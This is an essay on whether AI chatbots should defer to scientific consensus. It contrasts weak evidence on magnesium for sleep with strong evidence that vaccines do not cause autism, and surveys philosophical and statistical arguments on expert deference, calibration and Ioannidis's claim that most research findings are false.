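# Which questions people bring to AI, and how far a model should defer to published consensus

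## What it means for a model to defer to consensus

A language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text how to continue a passage or reply to a request. People ask chatbots that run on these models, such as ChatGPT and Claude, factual questions on nearly every subject. Someone might ask "Does magnesium help you sleep?" and then "Do vaccines cause autism?" The model can give a respectable answer to both by repeating what most published papers conclude, that magnesium may help a little and that vaccines do not cause autism. A reader would probably assume the two answers are equally well founded, but the evidence behind the vaccine answer is stronger.

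Researchers have tested magnesium for sleep in only a handful of small trials. In *Oral magnesium supplementation for insomnia in older adults*, Mah and Pitre (2021) searched for every trial that had randomly assigned older people with insomnia to magnesium or a placebo, and found three, with 151 participants in total. In the two that measured time to fall asleep, with 55 people in the analysis, those on magnesium fell asleep about 17 minutes sooner. The largest trial found no advantage on its overall sleep score. Mah and Pitre called the literature "substandard" for doctors making well-informed recommendations, but added that the trials may still support magnesium because it is cheap and easy to get. A newer trial has not changed the evidence much. In *Magnesium Bisglycinate Supplementation in Healthy Adults Reporting Poor Sleep*, Schuster, Cycelskij and colleagues (2025) gave magnesium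 or a placebo to 155 adults for four weeks. Scores on a 28-point insomnia scale fell by 3.9 points with magnesium and 2.3 with placebo, a barely statistically significant difference (p = 0.049, against the usual threshold of 0.05). None of the secondary measures differed significantly.

The claim that vaccines cause autism goes back to a 1998 paper in the *Lancet* about 12 children, which the journal later retracted. *Vaccine Safety* reports that the paper included no proper comparison between children who had received the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine and children who had not. *Does Vaccination Increase the Risk of Autism Spectrum Disorder?* lists some of the ways other researchers then tested the claim. One team followed up the 31 children who had reported gut symptoms after about 3 million vaccine doses, and found no autism among them after nine years on average. Another compared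 autistic children from before and after the introduction of MMR, and found that 18.4% of the earlier group had lost skills, against 15.6% of the later one. Different study designs tend to catch different errors, so agreement across designs is stronger evidence than agreement among the same number of studies of a single type. WHO's *Vaccines, thiomersal and autism spectrum disorder*, a review of studies from 2010 to August 2025, found that the papers reporting a link had a high risk of bias and very low strength of evidence, and that the most rigorous studies did not support a causal link.

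How well repeating the majority works depends on which questions people ask. A model that does so will mostly be right if most questions resemble the vaccine question, but if many resemble the magnesium question, it will present weak findings as confidently as strong ones. This leaves two questions to answer. The first is whether people ask AI about subjects with weak literatures more often than those subjects would come up in a random draw from published research. The second is what a model should do about it, and in particular whether it should trust the majority less where the literature is weak.

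### How training leads a model to repeat the majority

Developers build a language model in two broad stages. In the first, pretraining, the model predicts the next word in billions of passages, and the training procedure adjusts it after each error. Suppose that in those passages the question "Does magnesium help sleep?" meets with "yes" 70 times in a hundred and "no" 30 times. The penalty for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the word that came next. If the model gives "yes" a probability of *p*, its average penalty is −0.7 ln *p* − 0.3 ln(1 − *p*), which is lowest at *p* = 0.7. Training therefore pushes the model's probabilities towards the frequencies in the text. Nothing in the formula depends on whether the 70 passages came from trials or from advertisements. (Real models do more than count. They can pick up that passages in the style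 of a medical journal say different things from passages in the style of a sales page.)

How often a claim is repeated in text reflects its popularity as well as the evidence for it. *Diagnosing our datasets* (Jia, Sontag and Agrawal, 2025) searched three public collections of training text for 12 disputed medical claims and used GPT-4o to label documents as supporting a claim, opposing it or neither. Among documents that took a side on whether vaccines are linked to autism, 25%, 31% and 44% supported a link in the three collections. The share supporting the claim that magnets relieve arthritis ranged from 54% to 95%, and the share supporting the claim that fluoride in water causes cancer ranged from 56% to 75%. None of the three models trained on these collections denied the magnet claim or the fluoride claim.

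The models' errors tracked the share of documents supporting a false claim more closely than the number of those documents. In the Dolma collection, Jia and colleagues estimated that about 46,000 documents supported the vaccine–autism link and only 330 supported magnets, yet the models did worst on magnets. Models seem to err on a false claim when few people have rebutted it. The supporting documents came mainly from commercial health sites, personal blogs and news articles, with very few from research journals, so the majority view in a model's training text can differ from the majority view in the scientific literature. The samples were small, at most 100 documents per claim, and the models are old and weak by the standards of late 2026, so the pattern is more informative than the exact percentages.

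In the second stage, people or another model score the model's answers, and developers train it further to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. A rater who checks a health answer will probably use a reputable source, so this training should pull the model away from the view found on most web pages and towards the one in most reputable publications. This clearly helps on vaccines but may do little on magnesium, where raters find the same few trials and hopeful summaries as everyone else and add no new evidence.

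The wording of a question also affects the answer, even after tuning. When Jia and colleagues asked four general-purpose models whether there was any evidence for a disputed claim, 10% of the answers supported it, compared with 31% when they asked *how* the one thing caused the other. People do ask questions this way. In *What Patients Really Ask*, Xiong, Jia and colleagues (2026) judged that 16.1% of 4,012 common search questions about medicines rest on a false assumption.

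### Consensus, majority literature and deference

A consensus is agreement among nearly all the relevant experts. A survey, a formal assessment, or a body of evidence that nobody in the field contests can establish one. For example, the World Health Organization's vaccine safety committee assessed whether vaccines are linked to autism several times between 2002 and 2012 and found no link each time, according to WHO's *Vaccines, Thimerosal and Autism Spectrum Disorder, evidence review 2010-2025* (2025). UN News' *WHO expert group reaffirms no link between vaccines and autism* (2025) reported that the committee reached the same conclusion in November 2025 after examining 31 more studies.

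The majority literature is what most published papers on a question report, and it can exist without any consensus. For example, many papers report that magnesium has some benefit for sleep, but the official position as of January 2024, given on the *In the News* page of NCCIH, the US government's centre for complementary medicine, is that there is too little rigorous evidence to tell whether it works for sleep disorders. When studies are few, the majority can also depend on how results are counted. Mah and Pitre counted outcomes by the direction of the effect, significant or not, and found that five of seven favoured magnesium. Schuster and colleagues cite a review that counted trials by statistical significance, in which two found an improvement and three did not.

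Deference means giving a claim more credence than one's own reading of the evidence would give it, because others believe it. Suppose someone reads the trials of magnesium for sleep and puts the chance of a real benefit at 55%, then learns that most sleep specialists recommend it and moves to 65%. The ten-point increase is deference. A model that says "yes" only because "yes" was frequent in its training text behaves as if it deferred, though it may not have assessed the evidence separately. Current models can also look up the trials and assess them, and the estimate they reach can then differ from the majority's.

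### Certainty of evidence

Medicine's standard system for rating the strength of a body of evidence is GRADE (Grading of Recommendations, Assessment, Development and Evaluation), which has four grades of certainty. A high grade means the reviewers are very confident that the true effect is close to the estimate, and a moderate grade means they are moderately confident. A low grade means the true effect may be substantially different from the estimate, and a very low grade means it probably is.

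Evidence from randomized trials starts with a high rating, and reviewers lower it one level for each serious problem. Käypä hoito, the Finnish clinical guideline service, names all five standard reasons for lowering a rating in its summary on supplements and sleep: risk of bias in the studies, inconsistent results, indirectness (the studies measured something other than what reviewers want to know), imprecision, and publication bias (studies with disappointing results stay unpublished).

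Mah and Pitre graded the evidence for the 17-minute result as low. They took off one level because the trials' methods were poorly reported and another because 55 people were too few for a precise estimate (the plausible range was about 7 to 27 minutes). The finding on deep sleep lost a third level for indirectness, since more deep sleep need not mean less insomnia, and was graded very low. Five years later, Benjaminsen (2026), in *Magnesio para el manejo del insomnio en adultos mayores*, still rated the evidence for older adults as low to very low. A model that answers "studies show magnesium helps you fall asleep faster" reports the estimate correctly but omits the grade.

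### Replication and selection effects

A replication is a new test of a published claim on data independent of the original. Whether it succeeds depends on the criterion. When Schuster and colleagues planned their magnesium trial, they took into account an earlier one in older people. The earlier trial found an effect of 0.69 on the same insomnia scale, and theirs found 0.20. (These are values of Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of scores within them.) The new trial barely succeeded as a replication if it only needed a significant result in the same direction, but it failed if the effect had to be about as large as the original, because it was less than a third of the size. Its participants were also younger, so it was a loose replication at best.

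A field's replication rate is the share of tested claims for which the new study found the original result, by some stated criterion. This rate varies a good deal between fields. It is a rough measure of a field's reliability, meaning how often its accepted claims turn out to be right when someone tests them properly.

A selection effect is a distortion that arises when the cases one sees are not a random sample of all cases. For example, in one of the magnesium trials, the researchers reported a treatment effect on only one of the seven sub-scores of their sleep questionnaire, and had no analysis plan to explain the choice. A reader who sees only that sub-score may get a better impression of magnesium than one who sees all seven.

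The questions people ask a chatbot can pass through a similar filter. Suppose a literature has 100 claims, 80 solid and 20 weak. If each weak claim draws four times as many questions as each solid one, because people tend not to ask about what everybody already knows, then half of all questions concern weak claims, even though only 20% of the claims are weak. Finding out how closely real usage matches this example would require data.

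### Calibration and the Brier score

Calibration is how closely a source's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If a well-calibrated source gives 70% confidence to a set of claims, about 70% of them are true. A model that answers the magnesium and vaccine questions with equal confidence is badly calibrated on at least one of them, even if both answers are correct.

The Brier score puts a number on forecasts of this kind. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where a true claim counts as 1 and a false one as 0, and lower is better. Take three claims that later studies went on to test:

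| Claim | Forecast | Outcome | Squared gap | Squared gap for a constant 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | true (1) | (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 | (0.5 − 1)² = 0.25 |
| B | 70% | false (0) | (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 | (0.5 − 0)² = 0.25 |
| C | 20% | false (0) | (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04 | (0.5 − 0)² = 0.25 |
| Average | | | 0.18 | 0.25 |

Someone who always says 50% is off by one half whatever happens, so they score one half squared, or 0.25. The forecaster in the table beats that baseline despite one bad miss.

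The score also rewards honesty. If a claim has a probability *q* of being true and the forecaster states *p*, the expected score is (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). The first term is zero only when *p* equals *q*, so exaggerating and hedging both worsen the expected score. Calibration alone is a weaker test. If half of a hundred claims are true, a forecaster who says 50% every time is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone tell the true claims from the false ones.

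### Unsettled questions and disputed questions

A question is scientifically unsettled if the evidence is thin or the experts are divided. It is publicly disputed if the public or politicians are divided, whatever the experts think. People often run the two together, but they vary independently:

| | Little public dispute | Much public dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Scientifically settled | Is ibuprofen an antibiotic? (No.) | Do vaccines cause autism? (No.) |
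| Scientifically unsettled | Does magnesium improve sleep? | Does a higher minimum wage cost many jobs? |

In a May 2026 poll of 2,480 US adults, KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, found that 66% had heard the claim that MMR vaccines have been proven to cause autism. Among parents, 36% called it probably or definitely true. In November 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) rewrote its web page on the subject, replacing a statement that studies show no link with one that "studies have not ruled out the possibility that infant vaccines cause autism" (CIDRAP News, *After unprecedented autism-vaccine messaging change, scientists, advocates say CDC no longer trustworthy*). No finite set of studies can exclude a very small effect, so one could write a similar sentence about almost any two things. The change complicates any rule that equates consensus with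 the position of an official body, because the CDC and the WHO now gave different answers even though the evidence had not changed.

How much the public argues about a topic is a poor measure of how much scientists agree on it. A model that relies on this measure will hedge on vaccines, where it should answer plainly, and will be too sure about magnesium, which few people argue about.

People hold four main views on how a model should treat majority opinion. The first is that it should side with the majority of experts, because it will usually be wrong when it overrules them. The second is that it should give the majority a great deal of weight in fields whose findings survive testing, and much less in fields whose findings often fail. The third is that it should weigh the evidence itself and give the estimate the studies support, even where most experts disagree. The fourth is that it should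 report who holds which view and on what grounds, and leave the verdict to the person who asked.

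## The view that a model should side with the majority of experts

The case for siding with the majority of experts comes mostly from philosophers who were thinking about people. They concluded that someone who has not studied a subject should usually believe what the people who have studied it believe. On this view, a model should do the same, at least where it reads the evidence no better than an expert does.

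### Why thinking for oneself can do worse

Everybody believes far more than they could check. The philosopher John Hardwig wrote in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) that he accepted relativity even though he had struggled with first-year calculus and could not read the books that support it. He thought this was rational, because a person can have good reasons to think that somebody else has good reasons for a belief.

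Scientists depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig described a particle physics paper with 99 authors. Making the equipment took about 50 person-years, collecting the data took about 50 more, and one group spent about 60 analysing a third of the data. Many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues had arrived at a given number in the paper. Someone who insisted on checking everything personally would end up with cruder and less tested beliefs than these physicists. Hardwig concluded that laypeople may put objections to experts but should let the experts judge them. Laypeople may refuse to defer if they have reason to think an expert is biased, lying or giving in to pressure from colleagues. They should normally suspend judgement if the experts are divided.

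In *Is Critical Thinking Epistemically Responsible?*, Michael Huemer (2005) compared three strategies for a person of ordinary ability who wants true beliefs about a public controversy: adopting the view that most experts hold, giving up on the question, or assessing the arguments without giving any weight to who endorses them, as textbooks usually recommend. When the experts agree, someone who assesses the arguments alone gains nothing by reaching the same view, and is more likely than the experts to be mistaken if they reach a different one. When the experts are divided, people with more knowledge and more time have failed to settle the question, so an amateur probably shouldn't feel sure of the answer.

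Huemer compared the choice to having two measuring devices, one right 80% of the time and the other 60%. Someone who can use only one should use the better one. A natural reply is to use both. Suppose they err independently and that "yes" and "no" are equally likely beforehand. If both read "yes", the odds of "yes" are (0.8/0.2) × (0.6/0.4) = 6 to 1, or 86%. If the better device reads "yes" and the worse one "no", the odds are 4 ÷ 1.5 = 2.7 to 1, or 73%. The second device therefore changes only how confident one should be in the better device's answer. Huemer worried that people give their own impressions too much weight, so adding them to the experts' view may do more harm than good.

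He allowed exceptions. People have to think for themselves about matters no expert has discussed, such as a decision in their own lives. They may also do better than the experts on a question that isn't very hard, if many of the experts have been too biased to seriously try to answer it.

Huemer's argument applies to people with no special advantage over the experts, and a model that can read every trial of magnesium in a few minutes may not fit that description. Gregory Lewis (2017), in *In defence of epistemic modesty*, made a stronger claim that would cover such a model. He argued that even someone who knows a subject as well as the experts should give their own view no more weight than that of any other equally good judge. In his example, Adam and Beatrice are equally good at identifying trees and have heard all of each other's arguments. Adam gives 80% to the tree being an oak and Beatrice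 gives 40%. An outsider who knew only this would say 60%, and over many such trees would make smaller errors this way than by always favouring the same person. Adam knows everything the outsider knows about their reliability, so he should move to 60% too. His 80% already takes into account what he noticed about the leaves.

People who reject a consensus usually have a story about why the experts went wrong. Lewis asks them, "How are you better?" If political bias distorts economics, it probably distorts amateur economics too, and the professionals still know more. He gives the example of a student who learns in an introductory course that a minimum wage must destroy jobs, then finds that a panel of 38 economists was fairly evenly divided about it. The economists have all heard the introductory argument, so they presumably know something the student doesn't.

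Most philosophers who study disagreement reject this position, so anyone who always sided with the experts would have to reject it too. Lewis accepts that this is a problem and exempts the theory from its own rule, though he admits the exemption is inelegant. Huemer replies that he was addressing the experts, who have to judge an argument on its merits before anyone can defer to them about it. Neither reply is very satisfying as philosophy, but the problem seems to matter little for a model that answers questions about vaccines.

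### Condorcet's theorem

A majority can be much more reliable than its members, as the Marquis de Condorcet showed in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives the modern version. Suppose an odd number of judges vote on a question with two possible answers, and each judge is independently right with the same probability, which is above one half. As the number of judges grows, the probability that the majority is right rises and approaches 1.

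With 101 judges who are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right whenever at least 51 of them are:

P = Σ C(101, *k*) × 0.6^*k* × 0.4^(101 − *k*), summed from *k* = 51 to 101, ≈ 0.979

Here C(101, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* judges are right. On average 60.6 judges are right, with a standard deviation of about 4.9, so the majority is wrong only if the number falls at least about two standard deviations below the average. The majority is therefore right 97.9% of the time, although each judge is right only 60% of the time. By the same arithmetic, if each judge were right only 40% of the time, the majority would be right about 2% of the time.

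Real experts do not satisfy the independence condition. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012), who proved a version of the theorem under more realistic assumptions, described the condition as "notoriously violated". Two experts who have never met can make the same mistake because they read the same misleading study or learned the same faulty method.

Suppose all 101 judges rely on the same studies. In 80% of cases the studies point to the right answer, and each judge is right 70% of the time. In the other 20% the studies mislead, and each judge is right only 20% of the time. Each judge is still right 60% of the time overall (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2). But the majority is now right almost exactly when the studies are, which is 80% of the time, and adding more judges would not raise that figure.

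Statisticians express this kind of loss as an effective number of judges. If being right has the same correlation ρ between every pair of judges, the share of *n* judges who are right varies as much as it would among *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent ones. For 101 judges who are each right 60% of the time:

| Correlation (ρ) | Effective number of judges | How often a majority of that many independent judges is right |
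|---|---|---|
| 0 | 101 | 97.9% |
| 0.01 | about 51 | about 93% |
| 0.1 | about 9 | about 73% |
| 0.3 | about 3 | about 65% |

The figures in the last column are approximate because the exact values also depend on how the errors cluster. The effective number can never exceed 1/ρ, so at a correlation of 0.1 a whole profession is equivalent to at most ten independent judges. The correlation rises when experts share training or data, or cite one another. Twenty papers that support a claim by citing the same trial add little evidence beyond the trial itself.

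### Whether agreement comes from common teaching

Skeptic's *Who Should You Trust?* objects to relying on consensus at all. The four out of five dentists who recommend sugar-free gum sat through the same lectures and go to the same conferences. They have not each examined separate evidence, and most may never have read a study of chewing gum. Dentists with doubts may keep quiet for fear of mockery, so the whole profession could settle on a wrong answer without anybody noticing.

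In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) worked out how much a second expert's agreement should raise confidence in a claim. Suppose an expert accepts a claim 80% of the time if it is true and 40% of the time if it is false. Hearing that this expert accepts it doubles the odds, so someone who started at 50% should move to 67%. A second expert who judges independently, at the same rates, doubles the odds again, to 80%. But a follower's agreement adds nothing if the follower is equally likely to copy the first expert whether the claim is true or false. This applies to a follower who always copies the expert and to one who does so 80% of the time. Goldman called such a person a non-discriminating reflector.

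The calculation also provides a reply to the objection. A second expert's agreement can count as evidence without being fully independent, as long as it is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false. Suppose the second expert hears the first one's reasons, looks for flaws in them, and then agrees with 90% of the true claims that the first expert accepts and 60% of the false ones. That agreement multiplies the odds by 1.5 and raises the listener's confidence from 67% to 75%. Goldman thought that scientists who criticise each other's work could normally meet this condition.

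This seems to me a good reply for researchers and a poor one for dentists who repeat what they learned in a lecture.

The weight of a consensus depends on how many people could have caught an error, which may be far fewer than agree with it. *Who Should You Trust?* itself grants that the consensus on evolution is almost surely right, but it advises believing in evolution because the evidence is strong, not because scientists agree.

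### Which experts to count

Hardwig had described trust in experts as something close to blind. Goldman disagreed, because a layperson who cannot judge the evidence can often still judge the experts. He listed five things to look at:

- how well each expert answers the other's arguments
- how many other experts agree
- credentials and the opinions of third parties
- interests and biases
- past success, which he thought might be the best guide

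Experts' interests can matter a good deal. Goldman cited an analysis of studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies with non-profit funding reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. Counting the experts on each side can also mislead. If creationists outnumbered evolutionary biologists, Goldman would not have advised a layperson to side with the creationists, because he thought they relied more on a few leaders.

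A harder problem is that people choose what to become experts in. *The Paradox of Expert Opinion*, an online essay, points out that few people would become string theorists unless they already found string theory promising. It also reports that 70% of philosophers of religion accept or lean towards theism, compared with 16% of all respondents to a survey of philosophers. No one has to be irrational for this to happen. If people happen to meet different evidence early on, and those who meet favourable evidence see more point in entering the field, the field will fill up with believers.

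Lewis would correct for the selection and consult a wider group. On theism, he mostly discounts philosophers of religion because of this selection, and the world's many believers because they did not form their belief independently. He gives more weight to the tendency of well-informed people to be atheists, and puts the probability of theism at about 10%. He admits that these adjustments bring back some of the personal judgement that deference was supposed to replace, and leave room to fudge the answer.

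Comparing specialists with the wider field gives a rough idea of how much selection matters. *Who Should You Trust?* describes a survey that asked earth scientists whether human activity is a significant factor in changing global temperatures. Of those who mainly publish on climate, 97% said yes, compared with 82% of all respondents. The magazine suggests that journals may have shut out dissenters, and only 31% of the scientists contacted replied. Even so, selection into climate research can't explain most of the agreement, because most of the wider group agreed too. On theism the gap is 54 points, and the specialists' view has no majority outside the specialty.

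### Mavericks who turned out to be right

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander checked the first ten names on a popular list of scientists whose colleagues ridiculed their correct ideas. Hannes Alfvén, whose ideas physicists ignored for about thirty years, and the geologist J Harlen Bretz fit that description. Alexander gave half a point each to Subrahmanyan Chandrasekhar, whose work on black holes Arthur Eddington attacked while other leading physicists quietly supported it, and to Ernst Chladni, whose theory of meteorites won wide respect within ten years. The other six did not fit. Svante Arrhenius, for example, failed to impress his doctoral examiners, but leading chemists were soon competing to work with him.

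That makes three out of ten, on a list compiled to show how often science rejects its geniuses. We can't use the list to estimate how often mavericks are right, because it leaves out those who were wrong. Lewis thinks they are wrong much more often than not. Even the people he has seen praised as good contrarians seem to him to do better than chance but still be wrong most of the time.

Alexander used to share these lists but came to debunk them, mainly because of his own record. He had thought he was ahead of science in worrying about failed replications, then saw a poll in which 90% of scientists called the problem a crisis. He had doubted a popular test of unconscious bias, then learned that critical meta-analyses had been coming out since 2009. Each time he found that he was wrong, or a few years early, or that the media or industry had invented the "consensus" he opposed. He acknowledged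 that he might be fooling himself by counting as consensus whichever experts agreed with him. He also said that in three cases he would have got the experts' view completely wrong without a formal survey. A model that learns about expert opinion from news articles and blogs could easily make the same mistake.

### Vickers's 95% test

In *What is future-proof science?* (2022), the philosopher Peter Vickers proposed a test for whether a claim will last as long as science does. The relevant scientific community must be large, international and diverse, and at least 95% of it must be willing to call the claim a scientific fact. His examples include the claims that humans evolved from fish and that the Milky Way is a spiral galaxy.

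Vickers's main reason is historical. He argues that no claim that met his test has ever been overturned, despite plenty of opportunity, though sceptics point out that scientists have been sure and wrong before. His *Should we really believe scientific facts will last forever* lists some of the views that science has since dropped, such as the idea that the shape of a skull reveals mental strengths. He advises people who want to identify claims that meet his test to look only at the state of opinion among scientists, and not to try to assess the scientific evidence themselves.

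The conditions address several of the earlier worries. A diverse international community is less likely to share one set of teachers, and a large one is harder to fill with people who joined because they already believed. The wording also helps with the complaint in *Who Should You Trust?* that a scientist who is 51% sure of something may still answer "yes" in a survey, since someone that unsure would probably not call it a fact.

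The historical argument is hard to assess because nobody surveyed the scientists of 1850. Someone who already knows which claims failed has to judge whether 95% of those scientists would have agreed and whether they were diverse enough. (A later section covers cases in which a medical majority was overturned.) Such surveys are still scarce. Coda Story reported on Vickers's plan for an institute that would poll scientists directly. An early trial asked academics about the colour of grass and prompted a philosophical argument about whether colour is a property of objects, but the response rate was high, which encouraged Vickers to try again with a more straightforward question.

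### What the view asks of a model

A model that follows this view should learn what experts think from surveys and formal assessments, such as those of the WHO committee on vaccines, rather than by counting papers or web pages. It should also ask how broad the group of experts was and how many of them had checked the claim. If nearly all agree, it should give their answer plainly. If they are divided, Hardwig, Huemer and Lewis all advise suspending judgement or having little confidence in any answer. So the model should say that experts have not settled whether magnesium improves sleep, even if most papers point that way.

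The model may still read the evidence and disagree. Lewis separates what someone believes "by my lights" from what they believe after taking everyone else's opinion into account. He wants people to keep forming and publishing their own assessments, because a community in which everyone deferred would never discover anything. A model could likewise report that its reading of the trials differs from the specialists' view, while advising the user to rely on the specialists.

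Keeping a person's own estimate separate from the view they reach after deferring to others also prevents double counting. Suppose Adam's own estimate is 80%, and Beatrice and Charlie each arrive at 40%. The average is 53%. But if Beatrice has already moved to 60% out of respect for Adam, and Charlie averages her number with Adam's and his own, he gets 60%, because he has counted part of Adam's opinion twice. Chatbots make this mistake easy, because a model that only repeats the consensus is one of Goldman's non-discriminating reflectors, so a patient who hears the same thing from a doctor and a chatbot may have heard only one opinion.

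A model also has reason to be cautious about rejecting the consensus because so many people use it. Suppose a million people each ask a different adviser the same question, and each adviser has an independent 5% chance of wrongly rejecting the consensus. About 50,000 people will get a wrong answer, and most of them probably know somebody who got the right one. Now suppose they all ask one model that has the same 5% chance of error and gives everyone the same answer. The expected number of people misled is still 50,000, but there is now a 95% chance that nobody is misled and a 5% chance that all million are. If they are, comparing answers with friends won't reveal the error.

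A model that defers to experts will also mislead millions whenever the consensus is wrong. But the experts were already giving people the same answer, and the model can correct itself when they change their minds. People may take longer to notice an error that the model made alone. This advantage depends on experts forming their opinions independently of the model. If they start taking their opinions from it, they will share its errors, and their agreement will be weaker evidence.

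## The view that trust should follow a field's track record

Agreement among experts is better evidence in some fields than in others. If the claims that most chemists accept nearly always survive further testing, and the claims that most nutrition researchers accept often fail, a model should be more confident when it repeats the chemists' consensus. On this view, a model has to treat majority opinion as evidence and estimate how strong that evidence is before relying on it.

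The argument usually starts with a calculation about single studies. In *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, Ioannidis (2005) concluded that, for most kinds of study, a published positive finding is more likely to be false than true. Statisticians have disputed that conclusion ever since, but the same reasoning can be applied to a majority of experts.

### The probability that a positive finding is true

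Suppose researchers in a field test many possible relationships, such as whether each of a long list of foods affects the risk of cancer. Some of the relationships are real and the others don't exist. Ioannidis's formula has four inputs:

- *R*, the prior odds: the number of real relationships among those tested, divided by the number that don't exist
- 1 − β, the power: the chance that a study detects a relationship that is real
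- α, the significance threshold, usually 0.05: the chance that a study of a non-existent relationship comes out positive by luck
- *u*, the bias: the share of results that should have been negative but that researchers report as positive anyway, because of poor design, selective reporting or manipulation

For every non-existent relationship that researchers test, they test *R* real ones. Without bias, the real ones produce (1 − β)*R* positive findings and the non-existent one produces α. The share of positive findings that are true is therefore

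(1 − β)*R* / [(1 − β)*R* + α]

Bias turns a share *u* of the negative results into positive ones. That adds *u*β*R* true findings and *u*(1 − α) false ones:

P(true) = *R*(1 − β + *u*β) / [*R*(1 − β + *u*β) + α + *u*(1 − α)]

The next table shows two of Ioannidis's cases. The first is a large, well-run randomized trial of a treatment with an even chance of working. The second is a small exploratory epidemiology study in which only one in eleven suspected relationships is real.

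| | Strong test of a likely claim | Weak test of an unlikely claim |
|---|---|---|
| Relationships tested | 1,000 real, 1,000 not | 100 real, 1,000 not |
| Power | 80% | 20% |
| Bias | 10% | 30% |
| True positive findings | 800 + 20 = 820 | 20 + 24 = 44 |
| False positive findings | 50 + 95 = 145 | 50 + 285 = 335 |
| Share of positive findings that are true | 820 / 965 = 85% | 44 / 379 = 12% |

Both kinds of study would report a "statistically significant" result, so a reader who knew only that would have no idea which column applied.

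Pauker (2005), in *The Clinical Interpretation of Research*, pointed out that the formula is simpler in terms of odds. The odds after the study are the prior odds multiplied by a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable a positive result is if the relationship is real than if it isn't:

likelihood ratio = (1 − β + *u*β) / (α + *u*(1 − α))

The ratio is 0.82 / 0.145 = 5.7 for the strong test and 0.44 / 0.335 = 1.3 for the weak one. The weak test raises the probability only from 9% to 12%.

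The inputs also suggest which fields to be wary of. Small studies and small effects reduce power. When a field tests a great many relationships, usually few of them are real. Flexible methods and financial interests leave more room for bias. Ioannidis contrasted heart trials that enrol several thousand people with studies of molecular predictors of disease, which tend to be about a hundred times smaller. Diet research also has many possible relationships to test. *Summary and discussion of "Why Most Published Research Findings Are False"* (Card and Srivastava, 2014) describes a study that searched for research linking cancer to 50 ingredients from randomly chosen cookbook recipes, and found at least one study for 40 of them.

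### The dispute over how much research is false

The statisticians Goodman and Greenland published the most detailed criticism, *Assessing the unreliability of the medical literature* (2007). They agreed that more medical findings are false than most readers suspect, but denied that Ioannidis had proved that most are false. They mainly criticized his bias term. The next table gives the probabilities from Ioannidis's formula under his own assumptions and with no bias.

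| Type of study | Before the study | After a positive result, with Ioannidis's bias | After a positive result, with no bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large, well-run randomized trial | 50% | 85% | 94% |
| Meta-analysis of good trials | 67% | 85% | 97% |
| Meta-analysis of small, inconclusive trials | 25% | 41% | 84% |
| Small early-phase trial | 17% | 23% | 44% |
| Large exploratory study in epidemiology | 9% | 20% | 62% |
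| Small exploratory study in epidemiology | 9% | 12% | 29% |

With the assumed bias, a study can leave a hypothesis with a more than 50% chance of being true only if that chance was at least 50% beforehand. Goodman and Greenland (2007), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False: Problems in the Analysis*, therefore called the argument partly circular, because it assumes that most hypotheses are false and then assumes so much bias that hardly any study could show otherwise.

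They also thought the bias term lumped together practices that do very different amounts of harm. Suppose a trial finds that a heart drug improves heart function but doesn't clearly reduce deaths. A researcher might report both results but emphasise heart function, leave out the deaths, or manipulate the data so that the drug appears to save lives. Only the last creates false evidence about deaths, yet the formula treats all three alike. If a study searches through hundreds of genes, the low prior odds already account for that, so adding bias for the same reason penalises the study twice.

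Their other objection was that the formula treats every result below the 0.05 threshold as equally strong. For a study with 80% power and no bias, learning only that a result was significant multiplies the odds by 16. If the exact p-value is 0.05, the factor is only 2.7, which would raise a claim's probability from 1% to about 3%. If the p-value is 0.001, the factor is 99, which would raise it from 1% to 50%.

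In his *Author's Reply to Goodman and Greenland*, Ioannidis (2007) answered that his equations work with any significance threshold, and that almost half of the positive findings in recent observational studies had p-values between 0.01 and 0.05. He thought that most findings outside large trials and meta-analyses would probably have less than a 50% chance of being true, even without bias. He also derived that, however large and precise a study is, the probability that its finding is true cannot exceed *R* / (*R* + *u*), where *R* is the prior odds and *u* is the bias. With prior odds of 1 to 10 and 30% bias, the limit is 25%.

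Goodman and Greenland could cite the same limit as proof that the model makes persuasion impossible, while Ioannidis sees it as a reason to reduce bias. Their underlying disagreement is over whether 30% is a realistic value for *u*, which neither side had measured.

Ioannidis had also argued that findings are less likely to be true when many teams study the same question. Goodman and Greenland replied that a given positive study is equally strong evidence however many other teams there are. Ioannidis answered that he had calculated the probability that at least one team reports a positive result. Both calculations are correct, and the difference matters when a chatbot answers "a study found". If ten teams test a false claim, each with 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate, there is a 40% chance that at least one gets a positive result. Learning that at least one of the ten did so therefore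 multiplies the odds that the claim is true by only 2.5, compared with 16 for a positive result from a single study chosen in advance. If the other nine were negative, the claim is almost certainly false.

Repeated positive results are much more informative than a single one, as Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens argued in *Most Published Research Findings Are False—But a Little Replication Goes a Long Way* (2007). By Ioannidis's formula, one unbiased positive study with 80% power raises the probability that a claim is true from 9% to 62%, and a second independent one raises it to 96%. With 30% bias in each study, the two together raise it to only 40%.

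Jager and Leek (2014), in *An estimate of the science-wise false discovery rate*, tried to replace the assumptions with data. They collected 5,322 p-values from abstracts published in five leading medical journals between 2000 and 2010. When there is no real effect, p-values are spread evenly, so a significant p-value is as likely to fall between 0.04 and 0.05 as between 0 and 0.01. Real effects produce p-values that cluster near zero. They fitted a mixture of the two patterns to the data and estimated that 14% of the significant results were false.

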